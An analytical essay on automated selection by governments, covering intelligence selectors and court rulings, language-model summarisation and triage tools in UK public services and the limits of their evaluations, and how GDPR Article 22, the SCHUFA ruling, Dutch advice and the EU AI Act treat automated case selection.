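Selectors automate information acquisition, one of the stages in the four-stage model of automation. The court called their use one of the most important steps. It accepted that an agency could not list every selector in advance, because there are many and they change quickly, but the authorisation must at least identify the types of selectors. For each strong selector linked to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it is necessary and proportionate, and someone inside the agency must separately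 and objectively verify this justification before anyone uses the selector. An independent authority must also supervise the whole process.

The British rules did not meet these requirements. A government minister issued the warrants alone, and the applications did not have to include the types of selectors. An analyst who added a selector chose a reason from a drop-down menu and typed an explanation, but nobody else had to approve a strong selector beforehand. An independent commissioner could inspect these records later and in 2016 was "impressed by the quality of the statements". The court did not think later inspection could replace prior approval.

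The minister also signed a certificate describing what analysts could examine, but the wording could be as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". Such wording did little to restrict the analysts, so in practice what they could read depended on the bearers and search terms.

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to privacy, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). It also found that the rules failed to protect journalists' sources (Voorhoof, 2021).

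On the same day, the court set out the same safeguards in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Swedish law already provided for advance approval of categories of selectors, which suggests this requirement is workable. Sweden still lost because of other weaknesses, including its rules on sharing intelligence with foreign services and its system for reviewing surveillance afterwards.

### Judges who thought the safeguards too weak

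Three judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, agreed that Britain had violated the right to privacy but thought the court's requirements were too weak. They considered even the first stage of interception a significant interference, because the state obtains the messages of very large numbers of people, who may become more cautious about what they write. They also objected that the court had not examined how agencies choose what to discard.

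Their main disagreement concerned strong selectors. They wanted a judge to approve each one linked to an identifiable person, because a colleague of the analyst who requests it can hardly be impartial. A search for someone's name or address can also bring in messages between other people who mention it. A criminal court may examine an ordinary wiretap when prosecutors use the evidence, but bulk interception will normally never receive that scrutiny.

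In response to similar demands, the government had said that GCHQ used many thousands of selectors and sometimes had to change them quickly. This is a serious practical objection, but the three judges accepted that emergencies might need a different procedure. An independent body could also check a random sample of the selectors in use. This would show how often analysts' justifications were poor, though it would not protect each target in advance.

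Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further and would have allowed agencies to search only for messages to or from people under reasonable suspicion, with a judge approving each bearer and strong selector. This would have ended complex queries to discover unknown suspects, which the Intelligence and Security Committee considered essential. He also criticised the court for ruling without knowing how many selectors GCHQ used or how precise they were. The criticism is fair, because nobody can judge whether a search is proportionate without some idea of how many people it selects.

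In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the court also found, by 12 votes to five, that Britain's rules on requesting messages from foreign intelligence services did not violate the right to privacy. Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021) were among the five who disagreed.

### The NSA's selectors in Germany

Foreign intelligence services can supply search terms as well as messages. For years, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), used search terms from the NSA to search traffic it intercepted at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. The list contained millions of entries. In 2015, the German public learned that some of them targeted European governments and companies.

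The BND had checked the list mainly with software that looked for signs of a German connection, such as the country code +49 or an email address ending in ".de". This helped protect Germans, whose communications had strong legal safeguards, but the software was not designed to find a French ministry or an EU official. The BND also often did not know why the NSA wanted a particular internet address searched. In 2013, after the Snowden revelations, a BND employee searched the active list for European targets and found thousands.

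The government refused to show the list to the parliamentary committee investigating the affair. Instead, it appointed a retired federal judge, Kurt Graulich, who examined about 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected and found that many targeted government bodies in allied countries. But these were only the selectors that the BND's checks had eventually caught. To find out what the checks had missed, Graulich would have needed to examine a sample of the selectors that the BND was still using.

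The affair supports the three judges' doubts about internal approval. Having a BND colleague check the selectors separately would have achieved little if neither person knew why the NSA had chosen them. A judge would have had the same difficulty, but could have refused to approve unexplained selectors.

### The law in Britain, Germany and the United States

By the time of the 2021 ruling, Britain had already replaced the rules the court examined. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament amended in 2024, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk interception warrant, which provides the independent authorisation the old rules lacked. The warrant states the purposes for which staff may select messages, but analysts still choose the individual selectors. The commissioner reviews the minister's decision by the standards courts apply to government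 decisions in general. Pinto de Albuquerque argued that judges who can overrule a minister only for acting unreasonably do not truly authorise surveillance, although he did not assess the 2016 Act.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the BND must respect the privacy of telecommunications even when it monitors foreigners abroad, and that it must check search terms supplied by partner services. Parliament then created an independent council to oversee this surveillance, and the council began work in 2022.

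On 13 November 2026, the Bundestag passed a much broader reform (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). The government wanted to strengthen both the BND and the domestic intelligence service, while the opposition strongly objected. The new powers include secretly entering homes, blocking data streams and disabling servers (beck-aktuell, *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen*, 2026). Mistakes in choosing targets could therefore have more serious consequences.

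Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of people each year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). A federal court annually approves the programme and its procedures for choosing targets, but does not approve each target.

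When Americans communicate with a target, their messages enter the database. Officials can then search it using an American's name or email address, so they may select a person whom the agency could not legally have targeted. Critics want Congress to require a warrant for such searches.

Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on an extension. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that collection continues because existing court orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. In November the leading Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress met. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms. Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, objected to attaching renewal to a must-pass bill.

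According to government figures reported by McDaniel, Section 702 material feeds into more than 60% of the president's daily briefing. This is evidence that officials find the programme useful, but it does not show how many targets were well chosen or how often searches for Americans' messages were justified.

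## Language models that summarize and sort what officials read

GCHQ's computers discarded most messages before an analyst saw a list. In many other government offices, officials can open the whole file, but they start from a version that software has sorted or shortened. Increasingly, that software is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. An official who relies on the shortened version may never learn which facts it omits.

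Triage determines whether an official reads a letter or message, which official reads it and how soon. Extraction reduces a document to selected facts or labels, such as a date of arrival or the topic of a complaint. Summarising replaces the document with a shorter text that the model writes. A triage error delays a letter or sends it to the wrong desk, but whoever opens it can still read all of it. A bad summary looks complete, so the official who reads it may not realise that anything is missing or wrong.

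Suppose an asylum seeker says in a long interview that police detained her in 2021 and that her brother disappeared after she fled. If a language model's summary gives the year as 2019, a caseworker can find the mistake by checking the date in the transcript, but if it omits her brother's disappearance, the caseworker has nothing to check and would find the omission only by reading the whole transcript. Officials often regard summarization tools as mere preparation, and the EU's AI Act exempts some preparatory tools from its rules for high-risk systems.

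### Urgent messages and letters

Universal Credit claimants send their case managers about 2 million online messages a month. *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that flags messages suggesting a risk of harm so that staff can answer them first. The model is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. It searches for particular words and phrases, combines their weights into a probability, and flags the message if the probability passes a threshold.

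In 2024 the model flagged 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. At those rates, for every 1,000 urgent messages it would flag 797 and miss 203, while also flagging about 4,400 messages that were not urgent. This low hit rate is acceptable for a rare danger because a needless flag takes up little of a case manager's time.

The true number of misses is probably higher. The model learned from messages that specialist staff had flagged by hand, but they had considered only messages containing certain keywords. Urgent messages without those words were therefore labeled non-urgent in the training data, another case of selective labels. If the department measured the 2024 results against similar labels, it didn't count some of the misses. Suppose there were 250 more urgent messages without a keyword and the model flagged 50 of them. It would have found 847 of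 1,250, or 68%.

Case managers still read every message, so if the model misses an urgent one, the reply is slower. Staff previously took more than 24 hours to flag urgent messages by hand, and even an imperfect model can improve on that.

The department has published less evidence about a tool that scans letters. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a language model, BART, that processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day and estimates whether each one fits any of eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide risk and domestic abuse. Staff receive a daily list of matches and decide whether to act.

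Before launch, the developers tested the scanner on at least 15 invented letters for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and it made no mistakes. Even if the invented letters were typical of real ones, a scanner that misses nearly a fifth of the letters on a theme could still get all 15 right. After launch, staff reviewed the results every day and adjusted the thresholds, which improved the hit rate. A review limited to the daily list could not have revealed letters the scanner had missed, and raising the thresholds would probably have made it miss more.

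The department has published no miss rate for the scanner. It has kept its ordinary procedures for handling letters, so the scanner gives staff another chance to notice someone in trouble. Those procedures would protect people less if staff began to assume that letters missing from the list could wait. According to The Independent, an internal assessment concluded that letter writers "do not need to know" about the scanning. People who don't know their letters are scanned have no reason to telephone instead when their handwriting is poor or their letter mentions a crisis only in passing.

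### The trial of asylum interview summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two tools that Britain's interior ministry tried in 2024. One summarises the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers caseworkers' questions about official guidance on conditions in different countries.

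Staff using the summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. The users spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Staff recorded the times themselves, and the department chose the offices because they were available.

Technical specialists checked all the summaries before decision-makers received them, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Later checks found decisions of similar quality in both groups. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to mislead.

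None of the 11 staff whom evaluators interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But if a summary left out a fact and staff never saw it, they could hardly judge how that affected their decision. In a survey with only 26 replies, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, while 42% said it contained the right amount of information.

### Checks after the rollout

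All asylum caseworkers began using the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that wants the department to suspend both tools, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that they run on GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models.

Specialists now check only a small sample of summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that, for April to July 2026, 22% of 203 summaries failed the first review. Specialists examined 56 a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the 203. If the 203 were a random sample, the failure rate after second review across all summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

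The campaigners contrast these results with the 9% in the trial. The comparison is uncertain because the department has not explained how it chose the 203 summaries and may have applied different standards.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's rule for failing a summary. A summary fails only if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for consistency with the facts. Specialists also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot make it fail. A summary that omitted a claimant's account of torture could therefore pass if the rest was accurate and the specialist still considered it useful. Many specialists presumably would not, but the failure rate does not show how often important facts were missing.

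Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but Illingworth estimates about 70,000 from its average caseload. If 15% were faulty, the tool produced about 10,000 bad summaries and caseworkers reported fewer than one in a thousand.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

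Norris, the minister then responsible, told parliament that decision-makers had to read all the evidence before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). This rule is the main safeguard, but Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were time spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

This goes a little too far. A summary can remind caseworkers of a claim's outline, which may help them read the transcript faster, and 49 minutes is enough to read 50 pages at about a minute each. But caseworkers may concentrate on the passages the summary mentions and skim the others, and a record of total reading time would not show this.

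Asylum decision-makers are also under pressure to work quickly. In a survey by the official inspectorate before the rollout, 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). Managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no main asylum office was meeting its quality targets.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office neither shows them the summary nor tells them that it used AI. A legal opinion commissioned by the campaigners, which the Electronic Immigration Network reported in March 2026, stressed that the tools write new text instead of just indexing the original. It concluded that the department's use of them was probably unlawful, partly because applicants could not correct inaccurate summaries of their personal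 data.

The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to navigate interview records and policy information. It also promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate had asked the campaigners for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

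### Sorting responses to public consultations

British government departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and a language model labels each response with the themes it finds. Policymakers then see how often each theme came up. They can open the original responses, but any point the model did not label will be missing from the totals.

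In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger consultation on health and disability benefits. In both, reviewers saw each response with the tool's labels already ticked and corrected them where necessary.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Health and disability benefits |
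|---|---|---|
| Responses with no label changed | 60% | 73% |
| Labels that reviewers added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Labels that reviewers removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Median time to check a response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

Most corrections added labels the tool had omitted. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added nearly three labels for every one they removed. The incubator suggests that people are more inclined than the tool to include a theme. Labelling is subjective, so this may be part of the explanation.

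The headline F1 score does not show this pattern because a missed theme and a wrongly added one lower it equally. The score combines the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found with the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepted. If the tool finds themes A and B and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8 out of 1. It is also 0.8 if the tool finds all three and the reviewer accepts only A and B.

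The tool was particularly poor at identifying responses that did not fit the list of themes. In the Scottish consultation, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", because the tool had applied that label to people who, according to the reviewers, had given a reason. Someone who saw only the tool's totals would not have known that these people had given reasons outside the list.

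Reviewers later thought the tool's original, longer list had covered most of these points, so the officials' editing probably caused some of the gaps. In the benefits consultation, the tool could not choose "None of the above", an option reviewers used for 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200 of the 70,738 checked by a single person.

The incubator takes the 4.5% as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, and argues that policymakers care more about the order of themes than their exact counts. In the benefits consultation, the corrections moved themes by an average of half a place in the ranking. This is good evidence about common themes, but the calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. A consultation is also supposed to reveal problems that officials had not considered, and a single response from a specialist may be enough to reveal one.

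Even a small change in the order of themes can matter. For one Scottish question, the tool found 318 mentions of theme A and 277 of theme B. Reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B, so an official using the uncorrected results would have named the wrong theme as the most common.

### Comparing the tool with people

In the benefits consultation, two reviewers chose the same labels for 65% of responses, while a single reviewer left Consult's labels unchanged for 73%. The incubator concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

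The comparison favours the tool because every reviewer started from its labels. Suppose two reviewers independently change the labels on 27% of responses each. Both will keep the tool's labels on only 53% of responses (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make the same changes, each will agree with the tool more than with the other reviewer, whether the tool is good or bad. The test would have been fairer if the reviewers had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels, and they would have been less likely to overlook a missing theme.

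Similar caution applies to an analysis of more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry. Greenberg reported that the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The tool had two chances to agree, whereas each group had one. If agreement means giving the same answer, the tool's average rate of agreement with a single group was between 61% and 69%. That is still better than 55%, but the gap is much smaller than in the published comparison.

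The tool sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At 19 to 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 4,000 in that time, less than a tenth of the total.

The government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking everything, but wanted more confidence in the labels first. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the tool was still being tested on a few live consultations in September 2026, with a wider rollout planned for 2027.

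The Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* used a more cautious procedure, in which three models voted on the themes in each response. After each run, two researchers between them reviewed the results at least three times, corrected mistakes and used the corrections to improve the next run. Such thorough checking uses up much of the time that automation could save.

### What officials miss without these tools

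Officials also skim, forget and misunderstand. In an ordinary consultation, analysts usually list themes after reading only some of the responses, so they may miss a concern that appears only in the rest. Consult draws its list from all the responses. In an earlier test of Consult, two people who reviewed the same Scottish-style labels chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

The asylum inspection found worse problems. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the department's quality standard in the year to October 2025, before the general rollout of summaries. Another 40% were unsatisfactory although the outcome was probably correct, and 6% were probably wrong. Separately, a Home Office team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. The sample was small and the result is hard to reconcile with the 6%, but both sets of findings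 give reason to doubt that unaided casework is a safe baseline.

Inspectors found that interviewers had told applicants to limit their answers and had failed to explore important facts. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would leave out what the applicant had no chance to say.

Withdrawing an official tool might also lead staff to use others. In the inspectorate's 2025 survey, 15% of decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two the department developed. Inspectors found evidence that some had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters.

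This is a good reason to test summaries against how caseworkers really read instead of an ideal of careful reading. The Home Office has not published such a test, which would need to compare how many important facts caseworkers overlook in the same transcripts with and without summaries.

Such a test should also look for patterns in what the model leaves out. One caseworker may overlook threats from relatives and another a medical report, so colleagues have some chance of catching each other's mistakes. If every office uses the same model and it tends to leave out the same kind of fact, all of them may miss it. A consistent fault is easier to correct once someone finds it.

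### Making omissions visible

Links from a summary to the original document help readers check the summary. The designers of the asylum tool left them out to keep the trial simple, and some users said they saved little time because the links were missing. The country guidance tool provided references, and users said its answers contained enough information and references for 82% of their queries. This is evidence that staff find references useful, but neither trial measured whether references helped them catch errors.

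Ordinary links from the summary to the transcript do less to reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. Software could instead mark the parts of the transcript that the summary did not use, so caseworkers could read those first. Claimants or their lawyers could also check the summary for missing facts, since claimants know what they said.

To measure omissions, an agency could have specialists read randomly chosen transcripts in full and list the important facts before looking at the summaries. Reading 500 transcripts a month, at 72 minutes each, would take 600 hours. If the tool handles about 17,500 cases a month and saves 23 minutes on each, the checks would use about 9% of the time saved. If 15% of summaries had serious omissions, a sample of 500 would measure that rate to within about three percentage points.

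Detecting rare dangers requires much larger samples. DWP could have staff read 1,000 randomly chosen letters that the vulnerability scanner had not flagged. If none came from someone in urgent need, the scanner could still plausibly be missing up to 75 such letters a day.

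## When the law treats selection as a decision

When a tax agency uses a model to rank returns, it makes a choice about the people who filed them, but they can rarely challenge that choice directly. Legal remedies usually apply to decisions, such as a tax assessment or the refusal of a benefit, and agencies describe selection as a step before the decision. If the law treats selection itself as a decision, people may gain rights to an explanation and human review, and the agency may need a specific law before it can use the tool.

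### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has legal effects because it creates a duty to pay. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions include the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

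Organisations may make such decisions only if they need to do so for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies usually have to rely on a law, which must include suitable safeguards. People are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", even before they know whether the decision was wrong.

An agency can argue that case selection falls outside the article because an official reviews the case, so the decision is not based solely on automated processing, or because being selected for a check is not a significant effect. Both arguments became harder to make after a ruling about credit scores.

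### A score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly explained its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

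In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this division of responsibility. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it.

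The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A difficulty with this solution is that a score's legal status depends on how someone else later uses it. Suppose SCHUFA gives two banks the same low score for the same applicant. One bank refuses 98% of people with that score, while the other examines their payslips and lends to half of them. SCHUFA has done the same calculation for both, but it has probably made a decision only in the first case. The applicant may have no way to find out how either bank uses the score.

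Case selection adds another difficulty because officials use a risk score at two stages. If they check the 100 applications with the highest scores, the scores entirely determine whose files they open but should have much less influence on what they find there. SCHUFA's reasoning supports calling selection a decision if opening the file matters, but much less so if only the final assessment does. The ruling does not settle which one matters, because no investigation came between the credit score and the bank's answer.

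### The state advocate's opinion

The Dutch finance ministry asked Pels Rijcken, the law firm that serves as the state's advocate, about the rules that select tax returns and benefit applications for manual checks. The computer processes the rest without human involvement. When the rules select more returns than staff can handle, a second automated selection takes account of the backlog and available staff.

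Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) examined ten sample rules and concluded that eight involved profiling. Four of the ten show where it drew the line:

| The rule selects people who | Profiling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct mortgage interest for the first time | Yes | It applies experience with a group to an individual |
| Have past corrections or fines, or use a PO box | Yes | It predicts errors from earlier behaviour or circumstances |
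| Exceed the legal maximum for a deduction at their age | No | It compares an amount with a legal limit |
| Claim a disability tax credit that official records do not support | No | It checks a fact |

Pels Rijcken considered it likely that selection fell under Article 22. Selection does not itself change anyone's legal rights, but those selected must cooperate with a check, may wait longer for an answer, are more likely to have errors discovered and may be checked again in later years. The firm cited a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about Ola, a taxi-booking company that gave its drivers fraud scores. Ola used the scores only internally, but the court found that they significantly affected drivers, partly because they determined whether the company took further action.

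Pels Rijcken also considered the objections that a manual check does not change what a person legally owes and that the tax administration is allowed to check anyone. The firm thought the first objection was technically sound, but replied that people whose returns are checked are in practice more likely to face a correction. It replied to the second that using a general power selectively can still harm the people selected. It acknowledged that the courts had not yet decided the question.

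The opinion alarmed the government because Dutch law generally lets public bodies make automated decisions, but requires a specific law for those based on profiling. Çapkurt points out that no sector had such a law. If the state advocate was right, much of the government's automated risk selection was unlawful.

### When a check becomes a significant effect

The data protection authority gave the ministry a more reassuring answer in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), though it agreed that "profiling" and "decision" are broad terms. Any choice a system makes that has consequences for a person is a decision. A tool that labels 1% of applicants high-risk also profiles the other 99% by labelling them low-risk.

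The authority relied on the third condition to limit the article's scope. It said that an ordinary, foreseeable check normally has no significant effect, even if the person must spend time supplying documents or the check makes errors more likely to be found. The effect may be significant if the agency automatically shares the result with other bodies, keeps selecting the same person, or makes an unannounced home visit solely because of the score.

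Agencies may therefore use automated risk selection without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated and addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Being selected has consequences only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The people selected can find out about the selection, at the latest when they receive the final decision, though an agency may sometimes give a less detailed explanation.

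Human intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection rule works and can judge whether this case should have been selected. The authority also said, citing the EU court's passenger-screening judgment, that agencies cannot use a rule whose criteria nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network.

The childcare benefits model would have failed this test, because officials did not know why it had selected an application. Holding back a family's payment during the check was also more than an ordinary inconvenience.

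The authority's reasoning about people who are not selected is less convincing. Their tax assessment is fully automated and has legal effects, but the authority said it was not based on profiling, because the computer simply accepted the figures on the return. This reasoning holds for someone who filed correctly or underpaid. But a person who forgot a deduction and paid too much may miss a chance to have the mistake noticed, and Pels Rijcken had observed that a missed chance of an advantage can also be a disadvantage. The authority partly addressed this elsewhere in its advice, where it said automated systems should also flag mistakes that harm the citizen.

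### Objections to the authority's test

Çapkurt criticised the advice in 2025 for mixing two questions. Checking for discrimination and informing people are important duties, but they do not determine whether Article 22 applies. An agency that publishes its model may still choose whom to visit at home based on a score alone.

Çapkurt also thinks the authority puts too much emphasis on what officials know about the tool. The test under SCHUFA is how strongly the score influences their actions. Officials may follow a model every time even if they fully understand it, or carefully reject half its suggestions without ever having seen its formula. This is a good objection to using officials' knowledge to test whether the tool's selection counts as a decision, but they still need that knowledge to review whether a selection was justified.

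Çapkurt argues that if a profiling algorithm alone determines whether an agency investigates, the choice to investigate is probably an automated decision. The Amsterdam pilot would probably still have fallen outside Article 22, because employees used a checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed investigation.

The childcare benefits model is harder to classify because its scores had several uses and the records are incomplete. Çapkurt draws on a PwC investigation, which found that in 139 cases scores had helped determine whom to include in investigations of organised fraud. The tax administration had told the data protection authority that it never used the model to choose such cases. In another programme, a high score was the only reason for putting forward 56 addresses for investigation. PwC could not establish whether anyone had lost benefits as a result of these uses.

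A right that depends on how officials used a score is hard to enforce if nobody recorded how they used it. Çapkurt therefore objected when the government relied on the advice to reject parliament's request for a public list of all its profiling algorithms. The government said the tools did not fall under Article 22, but it could not know this without examining how officials used each one.

The scholars Zwenne, Voorn and Zamani disagreed with the authority's conclusion for a different reason. According to the summary of their article in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), they thought case law best supported treating selection as a decision in its own right when it significantly affects someone. On this view, an official's later review of the file does not change the status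 of the selection.

The authority replied that its advice covered more than Article 22 and had taken human rights law into account. This explains why it included duties from elsewhere in the law, but doesn't answer whether an official's later review can stop Article 22 from applying to a significant selection.

### What agencies know about their own tools

Drouen and colleagues asked 86 Dutch public service organisations about automated risk selection. Only 36 completed the questionnaire. After a single-question follow-up, 50 had answered whether they used such tools. Of these, 22% did, 68% did not and 10% did not know. Because the other organisations did not answer and some did not know, the true share among the 86 could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. The researchers left out municipalities, which run much of the welfare system, because only one had responded.

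The researchers also interviewed staff at eleven organisations and found no sign of tools that Article 22 would prohibit. This is weak evidence that agencies were following the law, because the researchers did not examine the tools and some organisations were still finding out which tools they had.

Many interviewees said that selection did not affect how staff later assessed a case. PwC had found the opposite at Toeslagen, where officials said they might search a high-scoring parent's documents more carefully to confirm the risk. Some organisations did not tell staff why a case had been selected, to keep them unbiased. Withholding the reason may prevent this kind of searching, but it conflicts with the authority's requirement that officials understand the selection.

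The data protection authority learned more by asking the tax administration for records. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the administration used more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented justification. For some tools, there was no human intervention or the administration did not know whether there was any. The authority said human intervention is not always required, but it doubted that the tools met its conditions and asked for a plan to test every tool. It also told the administration to consider whether it needed a specific law after all.

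The plan arrived on time, in December 2025. In an annex to its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), which followed in February, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered the plan detailed enough for testing to begin but raised further questions. The government's largest user of these tools thus began checking whether they met the conditions more than a year after the government had accepted the advice that no new law was needed.

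### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider revision of EU digital law. The new wording would list when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

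The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would help lenders and other businesses more than public bodies, which would still need a law authorising their automated decisions. It would not settle the Dutch dispute, because the article would still apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to amend it.

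### Preparatory tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and sets requirements for them, such as risk management, good data and human oversight. These uses include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, and systems that help officials examine asylum applications.

A system on the list can be exempt from these rules under Article 6(3) if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task. The Act's recitals give indexing, searching and translating documents as examples. The developer makes the initial assessment of whether the system is exempt and must document it.

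The exemption for preparatory tasks never applies to a listed system that profiles people, even if its task, such as case selection, seems preparatory. A model that estimates the chance that a benefit claim is wrong would therefore probably be high-risk, even if an official reviewed every claim it selected. Agencies could still argue that such a model is not on the list, because choosing claims to check differs from assessing who qualifies.

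A tool that summarises asylum interviews is more likely to qualify for the exemption, because it does not have to predict anything about the applicant and its developer could compare it to indexing. However, a summary that leaves out an important fact could materially influence the decision.

The Act treats tax authorities more leniently. Their ordinary selection of returns is not on the high-risk list, and under a recital, AI intended for their administrative proceedings should not count as AI for law enforcement. The rule about profiling does not change this, because it only prevents systems already on the list from using the exemption. The Act could therefore impose stricter requirements on a model that checks childcare benefit than on one that selects tax returns, even if both used the same data and put the same burden on a family.

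The difference is hard to justify by the effects on the people selected. Tax audits can be just as disruptive, and some tax authorities also pay benefits through the tax system. Tax authorities must still comply with the GDPR, and the Act's ban on predicting individual crime can apply if they look for criminal fraud.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to EU safety law. Public bodies will also have to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but according to Drouen and colleagues, this duty will not apply to existing systems until 2030. The Act may never cover a simple checklist like DUO's, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

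### Enforcement choices in American courts

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, and courts usually leave agencies to decide whom to investigate. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency has to weigh its priorities and decide how to spend its resources.

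Congress can limit this discretion by setting priorities in a statute, and the court left open whether judges could step in if an agency abandoned its legal duties altogether. Without such limits, someone harmed by a violation that a selection tool missed can rarely make the agency pursue it. The court's reasoning about resources is sound for individual cases but weaker when the complaint is that a tool consistently ignores one kind of violation.

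People who are selected also have trouble challenging the selection itself. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the company could not immediately challenge the Federal Trade Commission's decision to open a case against it. The company had to defend itself first, and the expense of doing so did not make the decision final. The Dutch authority similarly treats time and trouble as a normal part of enforcement when it says that an ordinary check is not a significant effect.

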